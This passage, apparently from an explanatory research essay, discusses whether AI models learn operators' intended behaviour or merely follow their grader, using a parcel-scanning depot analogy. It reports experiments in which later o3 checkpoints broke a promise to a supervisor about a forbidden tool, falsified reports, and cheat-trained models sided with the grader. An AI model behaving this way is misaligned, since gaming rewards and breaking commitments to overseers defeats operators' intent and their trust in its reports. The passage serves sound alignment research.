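This is good evidence that explaining a behavior can help it carry over to new situations. It suggests that a depot should teach a model why parcels need scanning, since a model that understood the danger might ask for a manual inspection if there was no scanner. But the experiments did not test this kind of transfer. Their scenarios gave the model a harmful action to recognize and reject, whereas a model can skip a scan without considering it. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would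 stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

### Models that follow the grader

A model might scan parcels in training only because it predicts that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, will check for scans. It would behave exactly like a model whose goal was to do what the operators wanted, until the scores stopped reflecting what they wanted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such disagreements by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preference the model follows.

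The training documents have to include both the grader's preference and the users' preference. A model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and follow the grader in order to help them. The researchers used training documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as part of a test.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

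| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. The later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless choices of programming style, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

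Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward its grader's preference. On one choice of style, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

This is strong evidence that the late version of o3 followed the grader in these tests, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also note that if the method showed no effect in a new model, the reason might be that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

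This experiment comes closest of the language-model experiments to the depot's problem, because the documents stated what people wanted and the late model usually followed the grader anyway. A similar agent might skip the scan even if it knew that the operators wanted it. However, the documents described a grader that favored completing the task over honesty, whereas a reward that omits the scan neither rewards nor penalizes it. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do if the grader ignored a step, or if no one had mentioned the step.

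More varied training may also help less here than it did in CoinRun, where some levels separated the coin from the wall, so agents that ran to the wall lost reward. But as long as the grader rewards the right behavior, a model that follows the grader gets as much reward as one that does what the operators want, however varied the tasks are.

None of the experiments on inoculation, reasons or graders trained a model in an environment that forced it to take a step and then removed that constraint. Researchers could do this by training agents in a depot where every route passes the scanner, then opening a bypass and counting how many parcels the agents still scan. They could also compare agents with and without a separate scanning option.
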